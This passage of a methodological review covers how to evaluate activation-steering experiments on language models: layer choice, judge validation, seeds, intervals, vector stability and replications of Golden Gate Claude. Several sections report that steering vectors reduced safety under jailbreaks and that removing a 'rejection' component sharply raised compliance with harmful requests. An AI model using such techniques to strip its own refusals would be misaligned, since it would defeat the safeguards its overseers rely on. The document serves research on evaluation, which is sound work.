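Some results were much worse than these medians. For hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B, the full search raised multiple-choice accuracy from 0.36 to 0.80, but the three-layer search reached only 0.66. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as three middle layers chosen in advance. Raj's best layers for the same Llama model all fell between 12 and 16, so fixed layers might do nearly as well as layers chosen by d′.

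A result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict this. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relationship between the separation of the examples and steering success (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). Their trait scores match those in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which is apparently another version of the same paper, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

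Hundia and colleagues compared layers for one behaviour at a time, whereas Bas and Novak compared behaviours only at layer 15. A measure that predicts the right layer for every behaviour may not predict which behaviours steer well.

Their definitions of separation differ too. Hundia and colleagues divided the gap by the spread to get d′, and Bas and Novak did not. This choice can change which case ranks higher. A gap of 10 with a spread of 10 gives a d′ of 1, while a smaller gap of 4 with a spread of 1 gives a d′ of 4. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. They measured success by the average trait score, not the gain over the unsteered model.

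Results still conflict on whether separation (d′) predicts which *behaviours* steer well. Braun and colleagues found that it did for multiple-choice questions on Llama 2. In later multiple-choice results from Hundia and colleagues, three behaviours had high d′ (corrigibility, hallucination and preferring short-term reward) and two had low d′ (survival instinct and sycophancy). On Gemma, the three-layer search raised accuracy by 0.40 to 0.74 for the first group and by 0.12 and 0.24 for the second. On Llama, however, survival instinct gained 0.32, more than any behaviour with high d′, partly because corrigibility started at 0.86 and had little room to rise.

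On this evidence, d′ is a sensible way to shortlist layers, but it doesn't replace the steered runs or help choose the steering strength. Because d′ uses only the examples used to build the vector, the shortlist can't leak information from the test set.

### What a score should include

Once the settings are frozen, the arms need a common scoring procedure. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposed four early criteria: testing steering in open-ended text like that of the intended use, considering the model's probabilities as well as the words it produces, making scores comparable between behaviours, and comparing with the unsteered model.

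One of their examples shows why probabilities matter. They steered Llama 2 7B towards short-term thinking and had it continue a sentence in which a "farsighted" person chooses between a new car now and a better one next year. The steered model's continuation had the person wait, which looked like a failure. But the model gave "latter" and "immediate" the same probability for the next word, 0.39, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the model's ten most likely words.

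To measure such changes, Pres and colleagues took 50 prompts for each behaviour and gave each prompt one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation, on a rescaled log scale. On the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model's preferences were least favourable, the short-term vector lowered the likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.05 and of the matching ones by 0.02. A single difference score would show a gain of 0.03, even though the vector had made the matching continuations less likely. GPT-4 wrote these continuations, so they may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write.

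The four criteria leave out fluency, relevance and side effects, which can matter a lot. As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength from 1 to 20, the target trait increased and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, though steering had a slightly higher trait score for personality traits. The steering average seems to include strengths that nobody would choose, so it probably overstates how much a well-tuned vector reduces coherence.

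Separate averages for behaviour and coherence don't show how often the two occur together. If 60% of the steered outputs show the behaviour and 60% are coherent, the share that meet both criteria could be anything from 20% to 60%. Measuring that share requires scoring both on the same output. AxBench's score, which is zero if any of its three grades is zero, is one way to combine them. Reporting the share of outputs that pass every criterion is simpler and easier to interpret.

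Researchers should also use the combined score to choose the steering strength. For free text, Hundia and colleagues allowed a setting only if more than 28 of 32 validation answers were at least minimally fluent. Without that filter, a judge could mistake nonsense for hallucination, and the search would select the strength that damaged the model most.

### Letters, words and invented codes

Gao and colleagues tested their social-norm vectors with the answer letters reassigned and in formats without letters. In the original format, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The reversed format swapped A and C. In the direct format, the model had to answer with the word itself. In the opaque format, it received a key to invented codewords, in which "dax" meant taboo, "blicket" normal and "wug" expected.

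A vector meant to move answers from taboo to expected might push towards the letter C or towards the meaning "expected", and the two effects would produce different results. The last column shows Gao and colleagues' average over all three pairs of meanings they tested.

| Format | Answer that means "expected" | If the vector pushes the letter | If it pushes the meaning | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
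| Original | C | Positive | Positive | 4.94 |
| Reversed | A | Negative | Positive | −0.00 |
| Direct | expected | None | Positive | 5.49 |
| Opaque | wug | None | Positive | 4.71 |

Neither explanation fits all four rows. The most likely explanation is a mixture, with a letter component strong enough to cancel the rest when the two conflict. The zero is also an average of differing results. Gao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and meaning pair, and six to eight of them were positive under reversal, depending on the random vectors used for comparison.

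Gao and colleagues calculated these numbers by subtracting the effect of a random vector for each question, then dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. A small but very consistent effect can therefore score highly. For example, an average difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 5, so a score of 4.94 does not mean that the vector changed nearly every answer. Each format also has its own scale, so 5.49 with words against 4.71 with codewords does not show that steering works better with words.

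Even the direct and opaque results don't show that the vector improved the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues also built a vector from prompts that contained only a label and no social situation. In the direct format, it raised the target word's score by 2.62 on a log-likelihood scale, close to the original vector's 2.85, but it had little effect in the other formats. Much of the original vector's effect in the direct format could therefore come from making the model favour a particular word.

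They also compared pairs of situations that differed in one detail. In one pair, someone cooks on a boat, which is expected if that person is the chef but taboo if they are the engineer. A vector that improved the model's understanding of norms should help it rank the chef's case above the engineer's. Compared with random vectors, steering lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs in all four formats, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. It made "expected" a more likely answer for both the chef and the engineer, which is unsurprising because the method adds the same vector every time.

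Gao and colleagues reduced the dependence on letters by building a vector under each of the six possible letter assignments and averaging them. The averaged vector raised the target answer less than the earlier vector in the original format (1.26 compared with 4.62), but more in the direct format (3.91 compared with 2.85). A team that tested only the original letters would have discarded the averaged vector, even though it was the better one.

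### From multiple choice to free text

Relabelling the answers can't show how a steered model behaves when it has no options to choose from. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 to be more corrigible, then asked it to authorise a change that would make its tone more formal. It authorised the change when given options A and B, but without options it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

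Two larger tests found that the gap between multiple-choice and free-text results depends on the behaviour. Gao and colleagues used the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2. The refusal vector greatly increased the model's preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but in free text the refusal score fell by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but raised the free-text score by 1.11. The hallucination vector raised both scores.

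Raj steered four models in both directions and had a judge score free answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered away from, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered towards. Refusal fell in one direction but did not rise in the other. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in *both* directions, so an experiment that steered only towards it would have looked like a modest success. The rise in both directions suggests that disturbing the models made them less accurate.

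### Side effects close to the target

A general exam like MMLU will miss damage to behaviour closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé studied this with overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models to refuse fewer of these requests, then measured the side effects on unrelated abilities and on the refusal of harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak, a passage of text designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak test combined 25 such passages with 100 harmful requests.

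The table gives scores before and after steering with a mean-difference vector. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
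| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The last column shows a substantial loss on every model, although the first two columns of scores alone would support a claim that steering made the models more helpful with little reduction in safety. Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent this loss by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples that the vector should promote. A method that removes the part of the vector associated with genuine refusal also lost between 0.09 and 0.25 on the jailbreak test.

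Steering mostly preserved unrelated abilities, though the mean-difference vector lowered MMLU accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B by 7 points. That drop was not statistically significant in their test, but it would exceed even the loosest of Raj's limits.

Goyal and Daumé chose each strength on validation data using the compliance rate on harmless requests minus the rate on harmful ones. The steered models stayed fairly safe on ordinary harmful requests, which were used in tuning, but did much worse on jailbreaks, which were not. Raj's maths results follow the same pattern. Adding jailbreaks to the tuning data might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the gain may not carry over to new attacks. It therefore makes sense to exclude at least one kind of attack and one unrelated ability from tuning.

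In Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé suggest that a vector for complying with harmless requests therefore also promotes compliance with disguised harmful ones. This is plausible, but they compared the steered model with an unsteered one. He et al. found that steering with a random feature could almost eliminate refusals, so a random-direction arm would be needed to show that this particular vector, rather than steering in general, caused the drop in refusals.

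Their second case had a similar outcome. Steering made models follow the supplied text more faithfully when it contradicted what they had learned in training, but it also made them more likely to be misled by irrelevant text.

### Blinded arms and checked judges

A judge who knows which outputs are steered may look harder for the behaviour in them. To blind the judge, the team can remove the names of the arms, shuffle all the outputs together and use the same instructions for each one. Raj hid both the model and the steering condition from the judge. Blinding doesn't always work, because heavily steered text often repeats itself and the judge can recognise it.

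Missing scores can also favour one arm. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing when their judge refused to score it or gave no clear number. If this happens more often with steered text, the arms' averages cover different prompts. Dropping the affected prompts from every arm, as Raj did with unfinished answers, keeps the comparison fair if the paper reports how many prompts were dropped and which arm's scores were missing.

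A blinded judge can still be inaccurate. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and Hundia and colleagues read through some of their judge's scores but made no formal comparison. Luo and colleagues used a capable model as their judge, and its agreement with their human raters was low.

Gao and colleagues checked their automatic scores more thoroughly. Three language models from different developers scored 918 free-form answers, and the median was used as the automatic score. Two people scored 180 of these answers without knowing the model, the steering strength or the automatic score. Where they differed by three points or more, a third person decided. Overall, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.93. The rank correlation was 0.97 for hallucination but only 0.65 for refusal, so a judge that works well for one behaviour needs a separate check for another.

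They also checked whether people and judges agreed about the *effect* of steering, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Across 12 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the two sets of effect estimates had a correlation of 0.89 and had the same sign in ten of them.

The check has to include steered outputs, because a judge's errors can differ between arms. As an invented example, suppose 20% of the outputs in both arms contain real hallucinations and the judge detects 90% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the other unsteered outputs, but 25% of the other steered ones, because it mistakes garbled text for invented facts. The measured rates are then

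unsteered: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22

steered: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.38

Steering appears to raise the hallucination rate by 16 percentage points, but the true rate does not rise. Checking the judge only on ordinary text would not reveal the error, and adding test prompts would make the false result look more certain.

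## Seeds, repeated runs and independent replication

Rerunning an experiment won't expose a biased judge, because the judge makes the same kind of mistake on every run. Chance errors, however, vary from run to run. Recorded seeds let a second team repeat the first team's random choices, but they don't show how much the result depends on those choices.

### Where chance enters

Random choices affect nearly every stage of a steering experiment:

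- The examples used to build the vector are a sample, and another 150 questions about flattery would give a slightly different direction.
- Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so a second training run learns a different dictionary.
- Each random-direction control is a new draw, and some draws disturb the model more than others.
- At any temperature above zero, the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities.
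- An LLM judge generates text too, so it can give the same answer two different scores.
- The test prompts are usually a sample from a much larger set of possible requests.

Suppose a team sets every seed to 42 and gets a rate of 60% each time it runs the code. The result is repeatable, but the rate with seed 43 might be 59% or 48%, and the team can't find out which by rerunning the code with seed 42.

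"Averaged over three seeds" is ambiguous. It can mean three sets of answers from one steering vector, which measure only the randomness in generating text, or answers from three vectors built from newly drawn examples, which also measure how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose five vectors from five fresh samples produce the behaviour at rates of 48%, 55%, 61%, 66% and 70% on the same prompts. A team that had built only the last vector would have reported 70%, but the average is 60%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 49% to 71%.

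### Why the same seed can give different text

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it needs no random numbers. The text can still change between runs because of rounding. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result:

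(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 rounds back to 256 each time. Graphics processors usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, which makes real discrepancies much smaller. But a model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on how the software divides the work. This division can change with the processor, the software version or the batch size (the number of prompts the model processes together). On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the server may compute an identical request slightly differently a minute later. Most of these differences don't affect the output, but a few change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

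Sampling with a fixed seed has the same weakness and a second one. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the software uses in order. If a team drops one prompt or changes the batch size, the software may use different numbers for later prompts.

Running the unsteered arm on a fast server and the steered arm in research code that handles one prompt at a time can distort a comparison. Giving all arms the same software, hardware, precision and batch size is safer. Running the unsteered arm twice shows how much the score moves without any steering. If those two runs differ by 3 points, a 3-point difference between the steered and unsteered arms is little evidence that steering had an effect. Some software can keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, though it runs more slowly. That makes a run easier to repeat, but the result could still change with another sample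 of examples.

### The uncertainty of a 15-point gap

In the invented example at the start, steering produced the behaviour in 60% of outputs and a random direction in 45%. With 100 prompts per arm, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.070

The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 7.0, or about 1 to 29 points. The true gap could be too small to matter or nearly twice the observed one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points each way would take about 750 prompts per arm.

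The calculation changes if both arms answer the same 100 prompts, as they should. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the steered output shows the behaviour, and c the number on which only the random-direction output does. Prompts on which the two arms agree cancel out of the gap, which is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

All four rows below have the same rates, 60% and 45%.

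| Only the steered output shows it (b) | Only the random-direction output shows it (c) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 8 to 22 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6 to 24 points |
| 33 | 18 | 1 to 29 points |
| 55 | 40 | −4 to 34 points |

The third row matches the independent calculation because 33 and 18 are the counts expected if the two outputs for a prompt were unrelated. The outputs are usually related, since some requests invite flattery regardless of the intervention, and the interval is then narrower. The interval can also be wider, as in the last row, if the two interventions work on different prompts. If a paper reports only the two percentages, readers cannot tell which case applies, so it should publish the result for each prompt.

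These intervals describe how one vector compares with one control on prompts like these. They don't account for the variation that would come from choosing a different vector or random direction.

### Several answers to each prompt

Sampling ten answers per prompt gives 1,000 outputs from 100 prompts, but they don't carry as much information as 1,000 separate prompts. Suppose half the prompts show the behaviour 90% of the time under steering and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. The variance between prompts is 0.09, and the average variance between answers to the same prompt is 0.15. With n prompts and m answers to each, the standard error is

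√(0.09/n + 0.15/(nm))

For 100 prompts, this is 4.9 points with one answer each and 3.2 points with ten. Treating the 1,000 outputs as independent would give 1.5 points, less than half the correct figure. Extra answers reduce only the second term, so once a team has a few answers per prompt, adding prompts helps more. A team that resamples its data to compute an interval should resample whole prompts, each with all its answers.

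### How far a vector turns when someone builds it again

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much a steering vector's direction depends on which examples are used to build it. For each of 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations, then built more vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine with the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees.

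Two teams working separately would probably differ by more than that, because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A rough calculation shows by how much. Let R be the typical length of a single pair's difference divided by the length of the true average difference. If the pairs vary independently, averaging n of them divides the squared length of the noise by n, and the noise in two separate samples is nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two vectors built from separate samples of n pairs is then about

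1 / (1 + (R² − 1)/n)

The same reasoning, adjusted for the shared examples, gives an R of about 5 for a behaviour that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs. For that behaviour, the vectors from two separate samples of 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.86, or an angle of about 30 degrees.

Whether a difference in angle between two steering vectors matters depends on the claim. In Luo and colleagues' audit, control directions at similar angles to the real vector kept nearly all of its effect. Two teams could therefore measure much the same average effect with different vectors. That would be fine for steering the model's behavior, but it would be a problem for a claim that either vector is *the* direction for sycophancy.

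Braun and colleagues found even larger differences in direction between steering vectors when they changed the format of the prompts. They compared seven formats, which differed in whether the text included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet every format had a positive effect on average, and none clearly worked better than the others.

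This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that the source of the activations can more than double the success rate. But Ye and colleagues scored free text, while Braun and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers and always read the activations at the answer or just before it. The seven formats also didn't include averages over long answers, which did badly in some of Ye and colleagues' tests.

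Braun and colleagues found that with 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same format varied so widely that the variation hid real differences between formats. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated draws had cosines above 0.99. That is higher than the rough formula gives for a behaviour with an R of 5, perhaps because large draws from a limited pool share many examples.

A team can check its own vector without running the model again. It splits the examples in half at random, builds a vector from each half and computes their cosine c. Under the same assumptions as before, two full-sized samples would have a cosine of about

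2c / (1 + c)

If the vectors from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.75, a vector from a new sample of the full size should have a cosine similarity of about 0.86 to the original. Repeating the split a few dozen times takes seconds with saved activations.

### Training the autoencoder again

An SAE feature depends on an entire training run, which takes more compute to repeat. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) provide small-scale evidence in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. To split a mean-difference vector into more specific parts, they trained autoencoders with only 16 entries on the differences between paired activations. Language models then described how each entry changed the output, and the team kept the entries that were relevant to the data, distinct from one another and consistent with their descriptions. They did this for biomedical text and unsafe answers, at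 two layers each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the procedure with one other seed.

The same broad topics appeared both times, including cell signalling, disease and treatment in the biomedical data, and hacking, explosives and refusal in the unsafe data. The number of usable directions changed in six of the eight cases. For biomedical text on Qwen it rose from four to six at both layers, while for unsafe answers at Qwen's layer 13 it fell from seven to five. These comparisons use descriptions and scores, so they don't show how far any one direction rotated.

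To test one consequence for behaviour, Hiramatsu and colleagues also steered with a vector meant to make answers less safe, then removed the part of it that their autoencoder had linked to rejecting harmful requests. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark on which a higher score means more compliance with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | Seed | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Unsafe vector without the rejection part |
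|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 13 | First | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| | Second | 0.028 | 0.096 | 0.373 |
| Qwen, 20 | First | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| | Second | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Llama, 15 | First | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| | Second | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| Llama, 23 | First | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| | Second | 0.016 | 0.006 | No rejection part found |

The large increase at Qwen's layer 13 and the smaller one at Llama's layer 15 appeared with both seeds. At Qwen's layer 20, the 95% interval for the increase over the unsteered model narrowly excluded zero with the first seed (0.002 to 0.046) but included it with the second (−0.011 to 0.025).

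One of the paper's arguments also looks weaker after the second run. Hiramatsu and colleagues note that the full unsafe vector left compliance at or below the unsteered level in three of four cases, and take this as a sign that the vector contains rejection as well as unsafe content. With the second seed, this happened in two of four cases. The large jump in compliance after removing the rejection part is better evidence for their explanation, and it also occurred with the second seed.

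The unsteered scores also changed, so the second seed must have affected something besides the autoencoder, such as the generated text or the choice of test prompts. Two seeds can show that a result is unstable, but they give only a rough idea of how much it typically varies. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that the split into parts isn't unique and depends on the starting weights, the training sample and the number of entries.

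Researchers can't match a full-sized autoencoder's features by index after retraining it, because the numbering is arbitrary. A practical test is to find the feature in the retrained autoencoder with the highest cosine similarity to the original feature, steer with each, and compare the effects.

### Effects that reverse on some examples

More seeds can't remove variation that belongs to the examples themselves. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report this variation in detail. For each multiple-choice question x, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the target behaviour:

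m(x, α) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line for each question. A positive slope means steering works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

"Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors" tested steering on 40 datasets. On several of them, almost half the questions had negative slopes, meaning that stronger steering moved the model away from the intended behavior. The slopes are calculated from logits rather than sampled text, so sampling randomness can't explain these reversals, and rerunning the same vector with another sampling seed would reproduce them.

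A confidence interval for the average doesn't reveal this problem either. Suppose the slope is +2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%. The average is +0.8, and with thousands of questions its interval would be narrow and well above zero, even though steering backfires on the 40%. A paper should report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way alongside the average and its interval.

Some of the variation came from the form of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that the target answer was A as often as B and, where relevant, "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better towards one letter, which was B for a test of corrigibility and A for a test of self-awareness. Models also tended to be easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". Balancing the examples used to build a vector keeps the letter out of the average difference, but it evidently doesn't make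 the model respond equally to both letters.

Tan and colleagues left much of the variation unexplained. Braun and colleagues later found that part of it can be predicted from the data used to build the vector. When the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, the vector tends to have a larger effect and to backfire on fewer questions. In a later thesis, Braun also found that vectors for more steerable behaviours tended to stabilise with fewer examples, based on plots of the results rather than a statistical test.

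If the pairs give different directions, their average depends more on which pairs the team happened to draw, and it suits fewer of the individual questions. A low cosine between the directions computed from two halves of the examples therefore warns that steering may be unreliable, as well as that the direction may be unstable. Both studies used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions, so this link needs testing on newer models and free text.

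### Rerunning files and repeating a finding

"We replicated the result" can describe very different amounts of evidence, depending on what the second team changed.

| Changed by the second team | A match supports | A mismatch could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same files, model and settings | The record is complete and the code does what the paper describes | A missing setting, different software or rounding |
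| The examples, test prompts and seeds, on the same model | The result doesn't depend on one lucky draw | Chance, or a first result chosen because it was high |
| The model, which needs a new vector | The finding isn't peculiar to one model | A real difference between models, or a poor vector or strength on the second one |

A rerun can reproduce a result exactly even if the original conclusion is wrong, because it also reproduces flaws such as a biased judge or a missing control. A failure to replicate on another model is the hardest mismatch to interpret, because researchers have to rebuild the steering vector and search for a new layer and strength, and a mistake in any of those steps could cause the failure.

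Tan and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Qwen1.5 14B, which differ in size, architecture and training. For each model, they ranked the 40 datasets by how well steering worked, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.769. The same behaviours therefore tend to be easy or hard to steer in both models, and they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

That is good evidence for the ordering, but it does not show whether the effects were equally large. The models also answered the same questions in the same format, so a shared tendency to answer "Yes" could account for some of the agreement. Two models are too few to establish that the pattern is general.

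Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, so that the test prompts differed from the ones used to build the vectors. The correlation between the models then fell to 0.586. Within each model, behaviours that steered well when all the prompts were plain mostly steered well in these tests too, with correlations of 0.891 on Llama and 0.694 on Qwen. The steering effect was weaker on average, especially on Qwen. It also tended to carry over less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two sets of prompts, although that relationship was weak. This is inconvenient for developers, who often want to steer a model in situations where it behaves differently from usual.

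### Repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on an open model

Anthropic's demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet did more than most papers to make feature steering well known. In one, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, and it suggested walking. When they clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, the model suggested walking across the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic also gave the public access for about a day to a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and sometimes spoke as if it were the bridge.

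No outside team can rerun either demonstration, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Other researchers can only look for the same effect in other models. Ronge and colleagues did this in January 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available autoencoders. Their approach assumes that models with similar designs, data and tasks learn similar features, and that results on Llama are therefore informative about Claude.

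They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, so Anthropic's central observation isn't peculiar to Claude. But they describe steering as fragile, because the outcome depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also struggled to distinguish features on similar themes, which makes replication harder because a second team could easily steer with a neighbouring feature. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often isn't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

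Another open attempt tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower, again on Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenters found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower, spread over seven layers. They began with the only such feature at layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, which had a maximum activation of 4.77 in the training data.

No single steering strength was good for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. At a strength of 8, the model answered the first prompt by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it wrote repetitive nonsense. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

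In a search over 50 prompts, the best steering strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues could steer Claude at five or ten times the maximum, but on this model strengths above about four times the maximum nearly always produced nonsense. A strength expressed as a multiple of the maximum therefore doesn't carry over between models, even for the same type of feature.

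The experimenters then compared steering with a system prompt that told the model to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. They tested both on 400 everyday requests, with answers of up to 512 tokens, and scored the answers on AxBench's three criteria using a different judge model. The prompted model averaged 1.67 out of 2 and the steered model 0.44. The steered answers mentioned the tower fairly often, with a concept grade of 1.03, but scored only 0.78 for fluency, compared with 1.55 for the prompted answers. The best steering strength had scored about 0.45 in the 50-prompt search, so choosing the highest scorer hardly inflated the search result.

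Clamping the Eiffel Tower feature instead of adding its direction made the model mention the tower more often without lowering the other grades. Wu and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 and penalising repeated tokens made the text more fluent. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty in AxBench because ordinary users rarely set one. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only slightly better than steering with one.

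Both replications used Llama 3.1 8B, so their agreement is weaker evidence about steering in general than agreement between two different models would be. Steering may be fragile in general, or only on a small model with these particular public autoencoders. Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated much stronger clamping, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Repeating the Eiffel Tower experiment on a much larger open model, with a carefully trained autoencoder and a new search for the steering strength, would help distinguish between the two.
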